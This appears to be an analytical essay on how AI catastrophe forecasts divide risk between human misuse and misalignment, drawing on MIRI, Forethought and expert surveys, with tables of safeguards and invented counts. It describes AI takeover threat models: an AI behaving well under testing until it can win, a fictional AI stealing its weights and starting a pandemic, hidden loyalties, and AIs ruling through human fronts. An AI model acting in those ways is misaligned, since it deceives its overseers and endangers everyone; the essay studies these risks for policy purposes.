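The best-known pessimists work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000 and based in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title sums up their thesis. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. According to Kraus's review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom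 Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Yudkowsky told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI.

MIRI's figure covers only extinction and assumes that nobody stops the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every ability. MIRI does not break the figure down by cause. No pessimist seems to have published a count that lists deliberate releases and human-AI alliances separately, so the argument below is a reconstruction from what MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares have written on related questions.

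### The argument in steps

1. Nobody can steer an AI that is able to end civilisation, if people build it with anything like today's methods.
2. So the orders someone gives such an AI don't settle what it does.
3. If one person doesn't build or release such an AI, someone else soon will.
4. So a malicious releaser changes at most the date of the catastrophe (from 2 and 3).
5. A faction that allies with such an AI never gets what it bargained for (from 2).
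6. A catastrophe belongs under whatever decides how things end.
7. So deliberate releases and human-AI alliances both belong under misalignment.

MIRI argues for premise 1 at length and makes claims close to premises 2 and 5. It supports premise 3, that someone else would soon do the same, only indirectly, by remarking that incautious projects can still rush ahead when cautious ones halt. Premise 6 is a rule for counting, and the argument needs it because someone who accepted all the other premises but attributed catastrophes to whoever started them would still count the release in case 1 as misuse.

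### Why a villain couldn't make a wish

MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe to give a very capable AI, from inner alignment, the problem of getting any particular goal into the AI at all. Stories about careless wishes are about outer alignment. MIRI thinks developers are nowhere near being able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence, so they couldn't cause even that sort of disaster.

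A villain who wanted a superintelligence to kill people on command would first have to solve inner alignment, just as a well-meaning company would. MIRI thinks that solving alignment could easily take several generations of researchers.

The difficulty comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves well. Nobody can work out the model's goals from those numbers afterwards. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured people who reproduced but left them with a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, an AI trained to follow orders might end up pursuing a goal that only coincided with following orders during training.

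Good behaviour in tests wouldn't show that an AI will obey either, since one that meant to disobey would have good reason to wait until it could win. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power.

MIRI expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to kill people because they use resources it could put to other purposes and because they might build a rival to it. MIRI imagines such a system as at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal, or about two hundred years of thought every week. A person who started such a system would be in no better position than anyone else.

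Kraus objects that AI companies can stop training partway, try out clever test cases and make changes, which no one could do with evolution. Kraus adds that companies might also use today's systems to help align the next ones. These are good reasons to doubt premise 1, but they apply more to a company than to a lone releaser, because someone who downloads an open-weight model and strips out its safety training has no team of engineers to check what is left.

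The rest of the argument depends on premise 1. People at MIRI agree that the consequences would be enormous if someone could steer a superintelligence. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that anyone who had one would in principle probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the fundamental danger is this power, along with the easier creation of dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI ever goes rogue. He worries that people who find rogue AI implausible dismiss the existential risk altogether.

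A pessimist can agree that such power would be dangerous but deny that any human would hold it. This view implies that progress on alignment would make some catastrophes count as misuse instead of misalignment without necessarily preventing them, because the releaser in case 1 would then have an AI that followed instructions.

### Villains and accomplices in the pessimists' own writing

*The Problem* mentions bad actors mainly to set them aside. MIRI holds that everyone dies whether superintelligence is built by a company or an army, in a democracy or a dictatorship. It denies that the "right" people just need to build it before the "wrong" ones do. MIRI compares superintelligence to a suicide bomb that goes off at an unpredictable time and kills its developer along with everyone else, unlike an ordinary weapon, which gives its owner an advantage.

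MIRI applies the same reasoning to the United States in its *Summary* of its governance research, written around April 2026. It argues that even if the country won the race to superintelligence and used it to exert power over others, the models would "immediately or eventually" end up with the power. The word "eventually" allows for a period in which a government or faction does get what it wants from its AI.

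The people at fault in the book's main story are careless rather than malicious. As Kraus retells it, a company trains an AI called Sable and does no real safety testing, and hundreds of businesses adopt it just as uncritically. Sable steals its own weights, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Whenever intelligence agencies detect its cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. Kraus finds this implausible, but it illustrates how investigators could mistake misalignment for misuse.

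Yudkowsky and Soares say more about accomplices, because readers ask whether people could make a deal with an AI. On the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they point out that many people have risen to power and promptly betrayed the backers they no longer needed. One of their examples is Mir Jafar, who commanded the army of Bengal in the eighteenth century. The British East India Company offered to help him become Bengal's ruler, and was soon effectively ruling Bengal itself.

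This is a closer parallel to case 4 than Cortés's alliance with the Tlaxcalans, since Mir Jafar wanted to rule his own country with a stronger outsider's help. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that other rulers rewarded their foreign supporters generously. The history shows that such betrayals happen, but we can't infer from it how often an AI would commit one.

Pessimists' main argument is about incentives. MIRI's *Can’t we make the AI promise to be friendly?* argues that people can't tell a real commitment from a lie, so they treat honest and dishonest AIs alike, and an AI with inhuman goals therefore gains nothing by keeping its word.

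The longer discussion on If Anyone Builds It uses the example of a second-hand car. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the seller wants $8,000. A buyer who can't tell whether it works should pay only if it is at least 80 per cent likely to. But sellers who notice that the buyer can't tell will offer their broken cars, so the buyer can't rely on the usual proportion of good ones. A faction preparing a coup is in the buyer's position, and its hurry makes the problem worse. Yudkowsky and Soares add that deciding that there is no other option doesn't help the buyer.

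### The argument applied to the four cases

How well the argument works depends on how capable the AI is. The table compares a superintelligence, as MIRI imagines it, with an AI that could help kill a great many people but could not take over the world.

| Case | With a superintelligence | With a weaker but deadly AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Released to destroy humanity | The order makes no difference | The order may decide whether anyone dies |
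| 2. Released for a limited crime | The crime is a brief prelude | The agent commits the crime and may or may not go further |
| 3. Released by someone who thinks AI should be free | It would have got out anyway | It may have had no other way out |
| 4. Allied with a faction | The faction loses its share | Each side needs the other, and the AI may keep its word |

The argument applies best to Case 4 with a superintelligence. The faction wants power, and an AI much stronger than the faction can always take power back. Even if the AI still needed human workers, it could depose the faction and keep the chip factories staffed. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion of when AIs could sustain themselves, one speaker says that AIs would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the chips before they could do without humanity, and expects this to come fairly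 late.

Even here, the word "never" in premise 5 is too strong. If an elderly general runs the country for ten years before the AI takes over, the general has received most of what the bargain promised, and the AI's later betrayal harms everyone else.

In case 1, the releaser wants extinction and gets it, but on the pessimist's account the order doesn't cause it, because the AI would have killed everyone for its own reasons. The final-control rule classifies case 1 as misuse on the assumption that the agent carries out its orders. A pessimist can accept the rule but reject the assumption, because in their view no superintelligence would carry out anyone's orders.

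Suppose someone tells a weaker agent to design a pathogen, order the materials and hire people to spread it, and the agent obeys. It needs fewer abilities than an AI that takes over, because it doesn't have to outwit its makers or escape their control. If it had been told to design a vaccine instead, nobody would have died. Premise 2 is therefore false of this agent, and the deaths count as misuse.

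In case 2, premise 2 is partly true of a weaker agent, which carries out the extortion because it was ordered to and does the rest for its own reasons. The claim that the releaser changes only the date looks more doubtful, since a moderately capable agent might become dangerous only because a criminal gave it money, servers and a start beyond any company's reach.

The sympathizer in case 3 gives no harmful orders, so premise 2 hardly matters, and the question is whether the release made a difference. MIRI grants that people could keep a superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground with no network connection or human contact, but it would then be useless. Companies build AI to change the world, and they give it the access it needs to do so. On this view, the sympathizer gives the AI access that the company was about to give it anyway. With a weaker AI and a more careful company,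 however, the AI might be unable to escape without the sympathizer's help.

### Misuse on MIRI's own list

Pessimists also consider misuse dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names four main risks: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher are on MIRI's technical governance team and say they speak for it rather than for MIRI as a whole, though MIRI's later summary repeats the four risks. They count misuse by "incautious" people as well as malicious ones, so the category could cover the sympathizer in case 3 and anyone who repeats the ChaosGPT joke with a stronger agent.

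Barnett and Scher rate each risk under four ways in which governments might respond to AI.

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world builds the means to halt AI development, then uses them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| The US government races to build superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments mostly leave companies alone | High | High | Mid | Mid |
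| Countries hold each other back with threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher rate misuse as high only where governments mostly leave companies alone, the response they think most resembles the present. In that world they expect companies to release very capable models openly, and they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. But risks with the same rating may not be equally likely. They call loss of control the default outcome if people build superintelligence soon, and they make no claim that strong about misuse.

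Pessimists about alignment don't say whether a deliberate release counts as misuse or misalignment. They warn that terrorists and hostile states could misuse powerful AI if it spreads to them. They add that this spread also makes loss of control more likely, because more people can then develop advanced AI and a coordinated pause becomes harder. A cult that trained and released its own AI might therefore raise their estimate of either risk.

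One reader objected that the report mixes catastrophes of very different scales, since people could recover from most wars and most acts of misuse but not from extinction. The reader added that a government may one day have to accept more of one risk to reduce another. Another participant agreed and suggested that readers who care most about the long-term future should give loss of control the most weight, then perhaps lock-in, then misuse and war.

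The objection is sound, and it affects how to read a pessimist's figures. A pessimist who counts only extinction could assign misuse a tiny share of the risk while expecting several AI-assisted attacks that each kill a million people. A legislator who read that share as a forecast of terrorism would badly underestimate the threat, even though the pessimist had made no mistake.

### How long AI could be both deadly and obedient

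MIRI's reasons for thinking that nobody could steer an AI are mostly about superintelligence, but Premise 1 covers any AI able to end civilisation. These are the same AIs only if nothing weaker than a superintelligence could end civilisation. The example of the obedient agent with the pathogen suggests that a much weaker AI could at least kill a very large number of people.

The pessimist can reply that such a period would be short. MIRI observes that once computers can do a task, they usually soon do it far better than people. Within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI also expects AIs to help improve AI faster. If the obedient period lasted only a few months, few would-be killers would have time to use it, and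 most of the danger would come afterwards.

Go may be a poor guide, because it is a single game with a clear winner. MIRI itself expects weaker AIs to have a strange mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills. An AI might design pathogens better than any biologist while still being very bad at running a secret operation for months. The dangerous period would begin when an AI gained its first deadly skill and end only when an AI had everything it needed to take over.

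Kraus also questions why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to be a point of no return. If abilities grow gradually, AI could be both deadly and obedient for years. Even a short period might be enough for one person who already had a plan and a downloaded model to act.

The policy that MIRI recommends could greatly lengthen the period in which AI is deadly but still obedient. Barnett and Scher want a worldwide halt before AI reaches dangerous levels, and think it might have to last for decades. If governments stopped a little too late, the period might last as long as the halt, and a pessimist could no longer reply that it would be short. MIRI expects the monitoring behind a halt to deal with misuse as well. But watching a few large data centres would be much easier than finding every copy of an open-weight model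 downloaded before the halt.

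## Checking whether a count hides misuse risk

A pessimist may give a low figure for misuse because they think people will rarely set off a catastrophe, or because they count most of the catastrophes people set off as misalignment. To find out which, we have to look at the individual cases behind the figure and what would happen if somebody prevented them.

### One set of catastrophes, four counts

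All the numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 100 futures that each end in an AI catastrophe, sorted by what happened.

| What happened | Catastrophes |
|---|---|
| Misalignment alone (case B) | 70 |
| Misuse alone (case A) | 5 |
| Someone released an agent to destroy humanity (case 1) | 4 |
| Someone released an agent for a limited crime (case 2) | 8 |
| Someone who thinks AI should be free released an agent (case 3) | 3 |
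| A faction allied with a misaligned AI (case 4) | 10 |

The last four rows are the mixed cases, which total 25. How many of the 100 count as misuse depends on how we treat those 25.

| Way of counting | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Final-control rule, if no AI this capable obeys anyone | 5 | 95 |
| Final-control rule, if the agent in case 1 does obey | 9 | 91 |
| Initiating-act rule | 30 | 70 |
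| Every necessary cause | 30 (deliberate human acts) | 91 |

The initiating-act figure is based on the assumption that the releases in case 3 were reckless and that people started all the plots in case 4. If the AI started half of those plots, misuse would fall to 25. The bottom row uses the but-for tests and adds up to 121 because 21 catastrophes needed both a person's deliberate act and an AI that went beyond its orders. Case 1 is not among the 21, since an obedient agent was enough to cause it. The row is labeled "deliberate human acts" because the sympathizer in case 3 intends no harm.

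So the figure for misuse can be 5 or 30 even though everyone agrees about what happened in each of the 100 futures. A reader who knows only the 5 cannot recover the 30, but one who has all three figures from the bottom row (30, 91 and an overlap of 21) can work out the two rows above it by subtraction.

The gap between the lowest and highest figures for misuse is the number of mixed cases. If a forecaster expects only one mixed case in 100, the misuse count is 5 or 6, and the choice of rule hardly matters. Asking a pessimist how many mixed cases they expect is therefore a quick way to check whether the classification could be hiding much misuse risk.

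### What preventing the mixed cases would achieve

Suppose the police and the AI companies somehow prevented all 25. The world might still suffer a catastrophe from another AI soon afterwards. Let *q* be the replacement probability, the chance that another catastrophe follows anyway when one is prevented. The number of futures that escape catastrophe altogether is then

25 × (1 − *q*).

This is 2.5 if *q* is 0.9 and 17.5 if *q* is 0.3. The result is the same whether we count the 25 as misuse or misalignment, so we can't use the label to decide how much effort to spend on them. A pessimist who gives misuse little weight because somebody else would soon cause the same disaster is assuming a high *q*, and has to defend that assumption separately.

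A high *q* alone is not enough, either. If *q* is 0.9 for every kind of catastrophe, preventing the 70 cases of pure misalignment saves only 7 futures, but the mixed cases are still more than a third as important as the pure ones. To give the mixed cases less relative importance than that, the pessimist needs *q* to be higher for them than for other kinds of catastrophe.

There is some reason to think it is. Stopping a criminal leaves every AI company free to carry on, while a method that made all AIs obedient would deal with both the criminal's agent and the companies' agents. But obedient AIs would bring new risks in place of the old ones, through the misuse that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn about. In case 4, for example, an obedient AI would leave the faction in power as dictators.

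The value of *q* can also differ between mixed cases. Someone might use an obedient agent to spread a pathogen years before any AI could take over the world, and stopping that person could save a great many lives for a long time. If *q* is 0.3 for cases 1 and 3 and 0.9 for cases 2 and 4, preventing all of them saves 7 × 0.7 + 18 × 0.1, or 6.7 futures.

People who argue about *q* also need to agree on a deadline. Suppose that after a prevented catastrophe there is a 5 per cent chance of another in each following year. The chance of at least one within *n* years is then 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 0.3 after 7 years and about 0.9 after 45. Two people who put *q* at 0.3 and 0.9 may therefore assume the same yearly risk, if the first is thinking about the next 7 years and the second about the next 45.

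Replacement reasoning has already influenced at least one important decision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race to superintelligence by saying it would happen even without him. He may be right, but if the head of every company reasons this way, each one's *q* is high only because the others are still racing, and an agreement that bound them all would lower it. A high *q* for one company, or one releaser, is therefore little evidence of what would happen if everyone stopped.

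### What delay is worth

If the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent each year, the next one would come after 20 years on average. Those years matter even to someone certain that it will come eventually, since about eight billion people would be alive to enjoy them.

People might also use the delay to make themselves safer. With the pessimist's *q* of 0.9, 22.5 of the 25 prevented catastrophes have a replacement on the way. If each replacement is due ten years later, and people have a 3 per cent chance in each of those years of finding a lasting way to prevent it, they will find one by the deadline in about 26 per cent of cases. That saves about 6 more futures, for a total of 8.4 instead of 2.5. Strictly speaking, the pessimist's *q* was too high, because it left out what people would do with the delay.

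Pessimists can hardly object to valuing delay, since they want a long delay from an international halt. They can reasonably object that stopping a criminal would bring a shorter one. A halt would stop the companies too, but after an arrest they would go on building more capable systems, and the next dangerous AI might be only months away. If the police kept the arrest secret, nobody outside would know there was extra time to use. A public arrest might do more good by frightening governments into acting.

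### The ruler who is only a front

A count can also mislead when it records one catastrophe as preventing another. This came up in the 2025 discussion under Davidson's post *AI-enabled coups*. A footnote in the post suggests that preventing such coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it.

One commenter objected that a human takeover might then be good news, because a successful coup ends the race to build AI, and that race causes most of the danger of an AI takeover. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it. A coup that ruled out an AI takeover would then be worth having if the chance of an AI takeover was above 10 per cent, as many people who worry about AI think it is.

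Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Redwood Research and one of Davidson's co-authors, replied, agreeing that an AI takeover would be much less likely once a coup had succeeded. But Finnveden argued that AIs that gave power back to the coup's leader were probably obedient all along, so an AI takeover was never very likely in that future, and the coup mostly replaced a future with no takeover at all.

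Another participant replied that misaligned AIs might keep using people for a while. Finnveden conceded this and asked whether a takeover counts as human or AI if the AIs are almost certain to end up in charge but for now keep a human ruler who sincerely believes he or she is in control.

In a hypothetical set of 20 successful coups, the AIs are loyal to the ruler in 8 and use the ruler as a front in 12. If a front counts as an AI takeover, there are 8 human takeovers and none is followed by an AI takeover, so human takeover seems to protect very well against AI takeover. If a front counts as a human takeover until the AIs dismiss the ruler, there are 20 human takeovers, and 12 are followed by an AI takeover. The rulers in those 12 coups eventually lose power under either definition. Finnveden observed that the practical effect on the chance of an AI takeover is also the same.

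Case 4 raises the same difficulty. Two forecasters who both expect an AI to let a faction rule for ten years and then take over could report opposite results because their forecasts cover different periods. A five-year forecast would probably count the outcome as a human dictatorship, and a forecast for the century would count it as an AI takeover. Anyone who argues that coups protect us from AI, or that they lead to AI takeover, should specify at what point the faction no longer counts as the ruler.

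### Surveys that divide the risk

Several surveys have asked experts about different kinds of AI catastrophe. The closest to a true count by source is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 responses. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other scenarios".

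In three of the scenarios, AIs pursue the wrong goals. In the first, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In the second, many AIs seek influence and then fail catastrophically. In the third, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. In the fourth scenario, AI worsens a war between people. The fifth is intentional misuse outside such a war.

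The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. Adding the medians would understate the total for the three misalignment scenarios. Their sum is at most 37.5 per cent, but when Clarke and colleagues totalled each researcher's answers for the three, the median total was 50 per cent. The medians also hide a lot of disagreement, as every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one researcher.

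It is unclear where a respondent should have put a mixed case. A criminal's release of an agent that goes on to dominate the world fits the description of the single hostile system, and arguably of intentional misuse. An alliance that wins a world war with an AI's help could also go under war. Clarke and colleagues wrote exclusions to separate some scenarios, such as misuse and war, but not misuse and the hostile system. A careful respondent could have chosen "other scenarios" and explained the case in a comment. The published summary doesn't describe those comments in detail, so readers can't tell whether the 20 per cent includes mixed cases.

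In a LessWrong discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of its designers acknowledged limitations in the "mutual exclusivity" of the scenarios. The survey also defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. The designers meant to include such cases but admitted that respondents may not have realized it.

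In 2023 a reader, Maxime Riche, used the survey to compare fields of work by matching each scenario with a field that might prevent it. Riche concluded that work on cooperation was only about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke replied that the results couldn't support this, because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work could make several scenarios less likely, as better cooperation might prevent both wars and misalignment. Riche doubted that the misalignment scenarios overlapped very much with the other two, which may be true, but the survey had no question about it.

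Asking which catastrophe happened can also mislead, because an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so a scenario loses probability whenever another is likely to come first. In the survey, 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues suggested that some of them may have come to expect other scenarios to happen earlier. A respondent who expects a terrorist to cause a catastrophe in 2030, and a misaligned AI to do the same damage in 2035 if the terrorist fails, would put all the probability under misuse, even though stopping the terrorist would delay the catastrophe by only five years.

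Newer surveys mostly don't ask experts to divide up a total. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers in 2023 how concerning they found each of eleven scenarios. More than half of the respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about more than half of the scenarios. Someone worried about case 2 could give high ratings to both criminals and uncontrolled AI. Respondents don't have to choose between the two, but their levels of concern can't be converted into shares of the risk.

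Respondents in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) could describe the biggest misconception about catastrophic AI risk in their own words. One wrote that the pressing danger was unethical corporations, not evil AI. Another objected to the emphasis on rogue AI because harm could build up slowly as AI spread false news, increased inequality and made military conflict more likely. Neither answer is clearly about a malicious user or a misaligned machine.

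The largest recent effort is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 experts rated 24 risks separately. They thought that 18 of these had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. These chances aren't shares of a single total, because they would add up to at least 180 per cent.

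This study does have a place for mixed cases. "Weapons & cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI as a tool. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could do mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues say the two categories overlap in practice, and that an AI that helps make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

Experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the category was among the five most severe. But nobody can tell how much of that figure involves human wrongdoing. The category's description explicitly includes misaligned systems. The top five is therefore not evidence that experts worry more about criminals than about misaligned AI, even though weapons and cyberattacks have an entry there and AIs that pursue unintended goals do not. A list like this one may include misalignment under capabilities,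 just as a pessimist's count may include human misuse under misalignment.

A survey could avoid most of these problems by asking what share of a set of imagined catastrophes would need a person's deliberate wrongful or reckless act, what share of the same set would need an AI that went beyond its orders, and what share would need both. In the invented example, the answers would be 30, 91 and 21 per cent.

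Finding people able to answer would be harder. Experts on terrorism or coups may know little about AI agents, and vice versa. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that experts are scarce in general and that too few people understand both AI development and several kinds of risk. Some participants wanted to test whether AI systems could give estimates instead, though others worried that the method was too new and untested.

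### Does the classification hide misuse?

A count may hide misuse risk from a legislator who sees only the figure for misuse. In the example, that figure can be 5 even though people's deliberate acts helped cause 30 of the catastrophes. The word "misalignment" suggests a fault in a machine and gives the legislator no reason to ask about the person who released it.

If *q* is below 0.8, preventing the 25 mixed cases would save more than 5 futures. That is more than preventing every catastrophe the pessimist calls misuse would save, even if none of those had a replacement.

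However, pessimists openly say they believe an AI powerful enough to end civilisation wouldn't obey whoever released it. They have not moved the risk from terrorists into another category without saying so, and Barnett and Scher list misuse among the main risks.

The low figure may also be a better guide to policy than the high one. If *q* is 0.9, preventing the mixed cases saves 2.5 futures, and a legislator who was told that people help cause 30 catastrophes would expect far too much from arresting those people. The initiating-act rule can also obscure the value of alignment, because it counts as misuse 21 catastrophes that an AI that followed its orders would not have caused.

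If the figure for misuse is published without the mixed cases, the classification hides people's involvement in them. How much danger it hides that we could remove by stopping those people depends on *q*. A high *q* is easy to believe for a superintelligence that several companies are about to build. It is much harder to believe for a weaker AI that is deadly only because someone ordered it to kill, and a low figure for misuse would be seriously misleading in that case.

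### A checklist for reading a count

1. What counts as a catastrophe? Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" means extinction to some people, and the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control to others. Saeri and colleagues' threshold was far lower, at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for example.
2. Is the figure a probability or a share? Ten per cent of all catastrophes is only a 2 per cent chance if the chance of any catastrophe is 20 per cent.
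3. What period does it cover?
4. Where did the mixed cases go, and how many were there? If the forecaster can't say, treat the figure for misuse as a minimum.
5. What would happen if someone prevented these catastrophes? Look for an estimate of *q*, and for how long a replacement would take to arrive.
6. How bad is each outcome? A count gives every catastrophe the same weight. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that AIs may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, so even the usual assumption that AI takeover is worse is open to dispute.
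7. Who answered, and what choices did they have? *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the wording of questions, the selection of experts and the numbers people see first can all distort surveys. A list with three kinds of misalignment and one kind of misuse may draw more answers towards misalignment than a list with one of each.

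## Choosing safeguards when people and AI are both at fault

Someone choosing safeguards may not need to decide whether a case is misuse or misalignment. Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation, whoever leads it.

Ngo argues on technical grounds that a developer who works hard to prevent misuse will do much of the work needed to guard against misalignment. Software that monitors users for suspicious requests can use most of the same infrastructure as software that monitors the AI for suspicious actions. Ngo also compares jailbreaking, in which a person words a message to get past a model's refusal training, with a misaligned AI passing hidden messages to another AI. In both cases, the developer needs a model that won't cause harm in response to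 a cleverly written message.

One governance argument is that the choice of safeguards should depend more on the size and kind of actor than on whether a human or an AI is to blame. A misaligned AI might run on a server in the Bahamas, serve a million customers of an AI company, or operate throughout a major military. All three are cases of misalignment, but they call for very different responses.

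Ngo's example of misuse is biological weapons. Ngo thinks states have probably built most of the worst ones, and states will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes a model's weights. If states are the main danger, restricting open-weight models barely slows the attacker and takes a useful tool away from defenders. In that case, the threat of bioweapons may be a reason to keep models open, although people often cite it as a reason to restrict them because terrorists could use an open model to make a weapon.

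Whether to publish a model depends partly on how much it would help defenders. Barnett and Scher, who expect such weapons to be much easier to make than to defend against, would probably say it wouldn't help them enough. Actors who can build a weapon also differ in how likely they are to use it. A government has its own population to protect and enemies who could retaliate, while a cult that wants the world to end has neither reason to hold back. This difference alone doesn't settle whether to publish a model.

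The definition of a misaligned coalition fits case 4, the alliance, much better than cases 1 to 3, because the releasers in those cases aren't trying to grab power, although their agents might. Ngo admits to having no clear way to classify coalitions beyond a range from small to large, but that range helps in choosing safeguards. Cases 1 to 3 need only one person with a computer, while case 4 at full scale needs people who already hold important positions, so different safeguards work against each.

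### Seven safeguards and the four cases

| Safeguard | What it interrupts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Theft of a closed model for release in cases 1 to 3, and smuggling by the AI's allies in case 4 | Open-weight models, and a faction in case 4 that already runs the AI company |
| Limiting access to vetted users | A stranger's attempt to get a dangerous model in cases 1 to 3 | Open-weight models, and insiders in any case |
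| Training models to refuse | The order to kill in case 1, the crime in case 2 and the plotters' requests in case 4 | Case 3, which has no harmful order, a misaligned AI that wants the plot in case 4 to succeed, and models from which someone has removed the refusals |
| Checking models for hidden loyalties | The faction's reliance on a disloyal AI in case 4, and possibly the publication of a model with ends of its own in cases 2 and 3 | Case 1, where the agent only has to follow its orders |
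| Transparency about capabilities | A faction's secret build-up in case 4, and attacks in cases 1 to 3 on weaknesses that defenders have had time to repair | The release itself in cases 1 to 3 |
| Legal limits on seizing power | The orders that officials and soldiers would have to carry out in case 4 | Cases 1 to 3, where nobody is trying to take office |
| Halting frontier development | The creation of more capable AI for any of the four cases | Models that people have already downloaded, and secret projects |

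Weight security, access limits and refusal training work only while a company controls the model. If the model is open-weight, all three fail at once, so a planner shouldn't count them as three independent defences against cases 1 to 3. The developer's decision whether to publish the weights therefore matters far more than anything it does afterwards.

The same three safeguards are weak against a faction that runs the AI company. Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* considers senior executives the most serious threat to a company's security, because they may have, or demand, the permissions needed to access an unrestricted model. It recommends dividing model development among separate teams and having several people review the code. Developers could also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places, so that others could check whether anyone had altered the weights.

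Checks for hidden loyalties depend on how much the auditors can see. Forethought cites an experiment in which the teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. An outside auditor therefore needs the company's cooperation, which a faction in charge of the company would have strong reason to refuse.

Legal limits would include rules about what AI systems may do. Forethought suggests training government AIs to obey the law and not to serve partisan interests. It also suggests splitting control of military AI among many officers and, more speculatively, forbidding fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove such rules. Forethought answers that the attempt would alarm other powerful people, and that many potential plotters are opportunists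 who might never think of a coup until an unrestricted AI told them it was the best way to achieve their aims. This is a good reason to restrict AI systems, but it is less reassuring in case 4, where the misaligned AI may be looking for a partner and can suggest a coup itself.

A halt covers the most cases, and it is the only safeguard in the table that would also keep other catastrophes from replacing the ones it averted. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill for a halt in September 2026, but it has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban any AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", as well as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Enforcing the ban would not require proving whose idea the disempowerment was. Individuals who broke it could go to prison for up to 20 years,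 and the bill would make it US policy to seek similar limits in other countries. The ban could do little about a weaker agent that someone had already downloaded and that was deadly only because it followed orders.

### One project or several

In the online discussion *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson argues that most measures against a human takeover also make an AI takeover less likely. The list includes:

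- audits of whether models have hidden aims
- security against tampering with the weights
- obstacles to inserting secret loyalties, which would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to pass its aims on to the next model
- guardrails and other controls on what AIs can do
- clear rules for AIs in governments and armies, which leave people and AIs less room to exploit their positions
- transparency about what AIs can do and what large amounts of computing power are being used for

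Davidson is less sure about transparency. Someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might worry that transparency would hinder it, but Davidson thinks no company or project deserves that much trust.

The main exception is a centralised project, in which one organisation develops all of a country's most advanced AI. Davidson guesses that it would make misalignment less likely but a human power grab more likely. According to Forethought, centralisation could reduce the pressure to race, allow more spending on safety and make weights harder to steal. But no rival would be advanced enough to check the project's models for secret loyalties, and the government and army would depend on a single supplier. The project's leaders would also have less commercial reason to share their best systems.

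We can use invented numbers to illustrate how this affects case 4. Suppose that having one project instead of several lowers the chance that the most powerful AI is misaligned from 40 to 20 per cent, but raises the chance that a faction tries to seize power from 5 to 15 per cent. For simplicity, assume that these risks are independent, that every such attempt succeeds and that every misaligned AI eventually takes over.

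| Outcome | Several projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes over without a human plot | 38% | 17% |
| A faction allies with a misaligned AI, which then discards it (case 4) | 2% | 3% |
| A faction takes over with an obedient AI | 3% | 12% |
| Nobody takes over | 57% | 68% |

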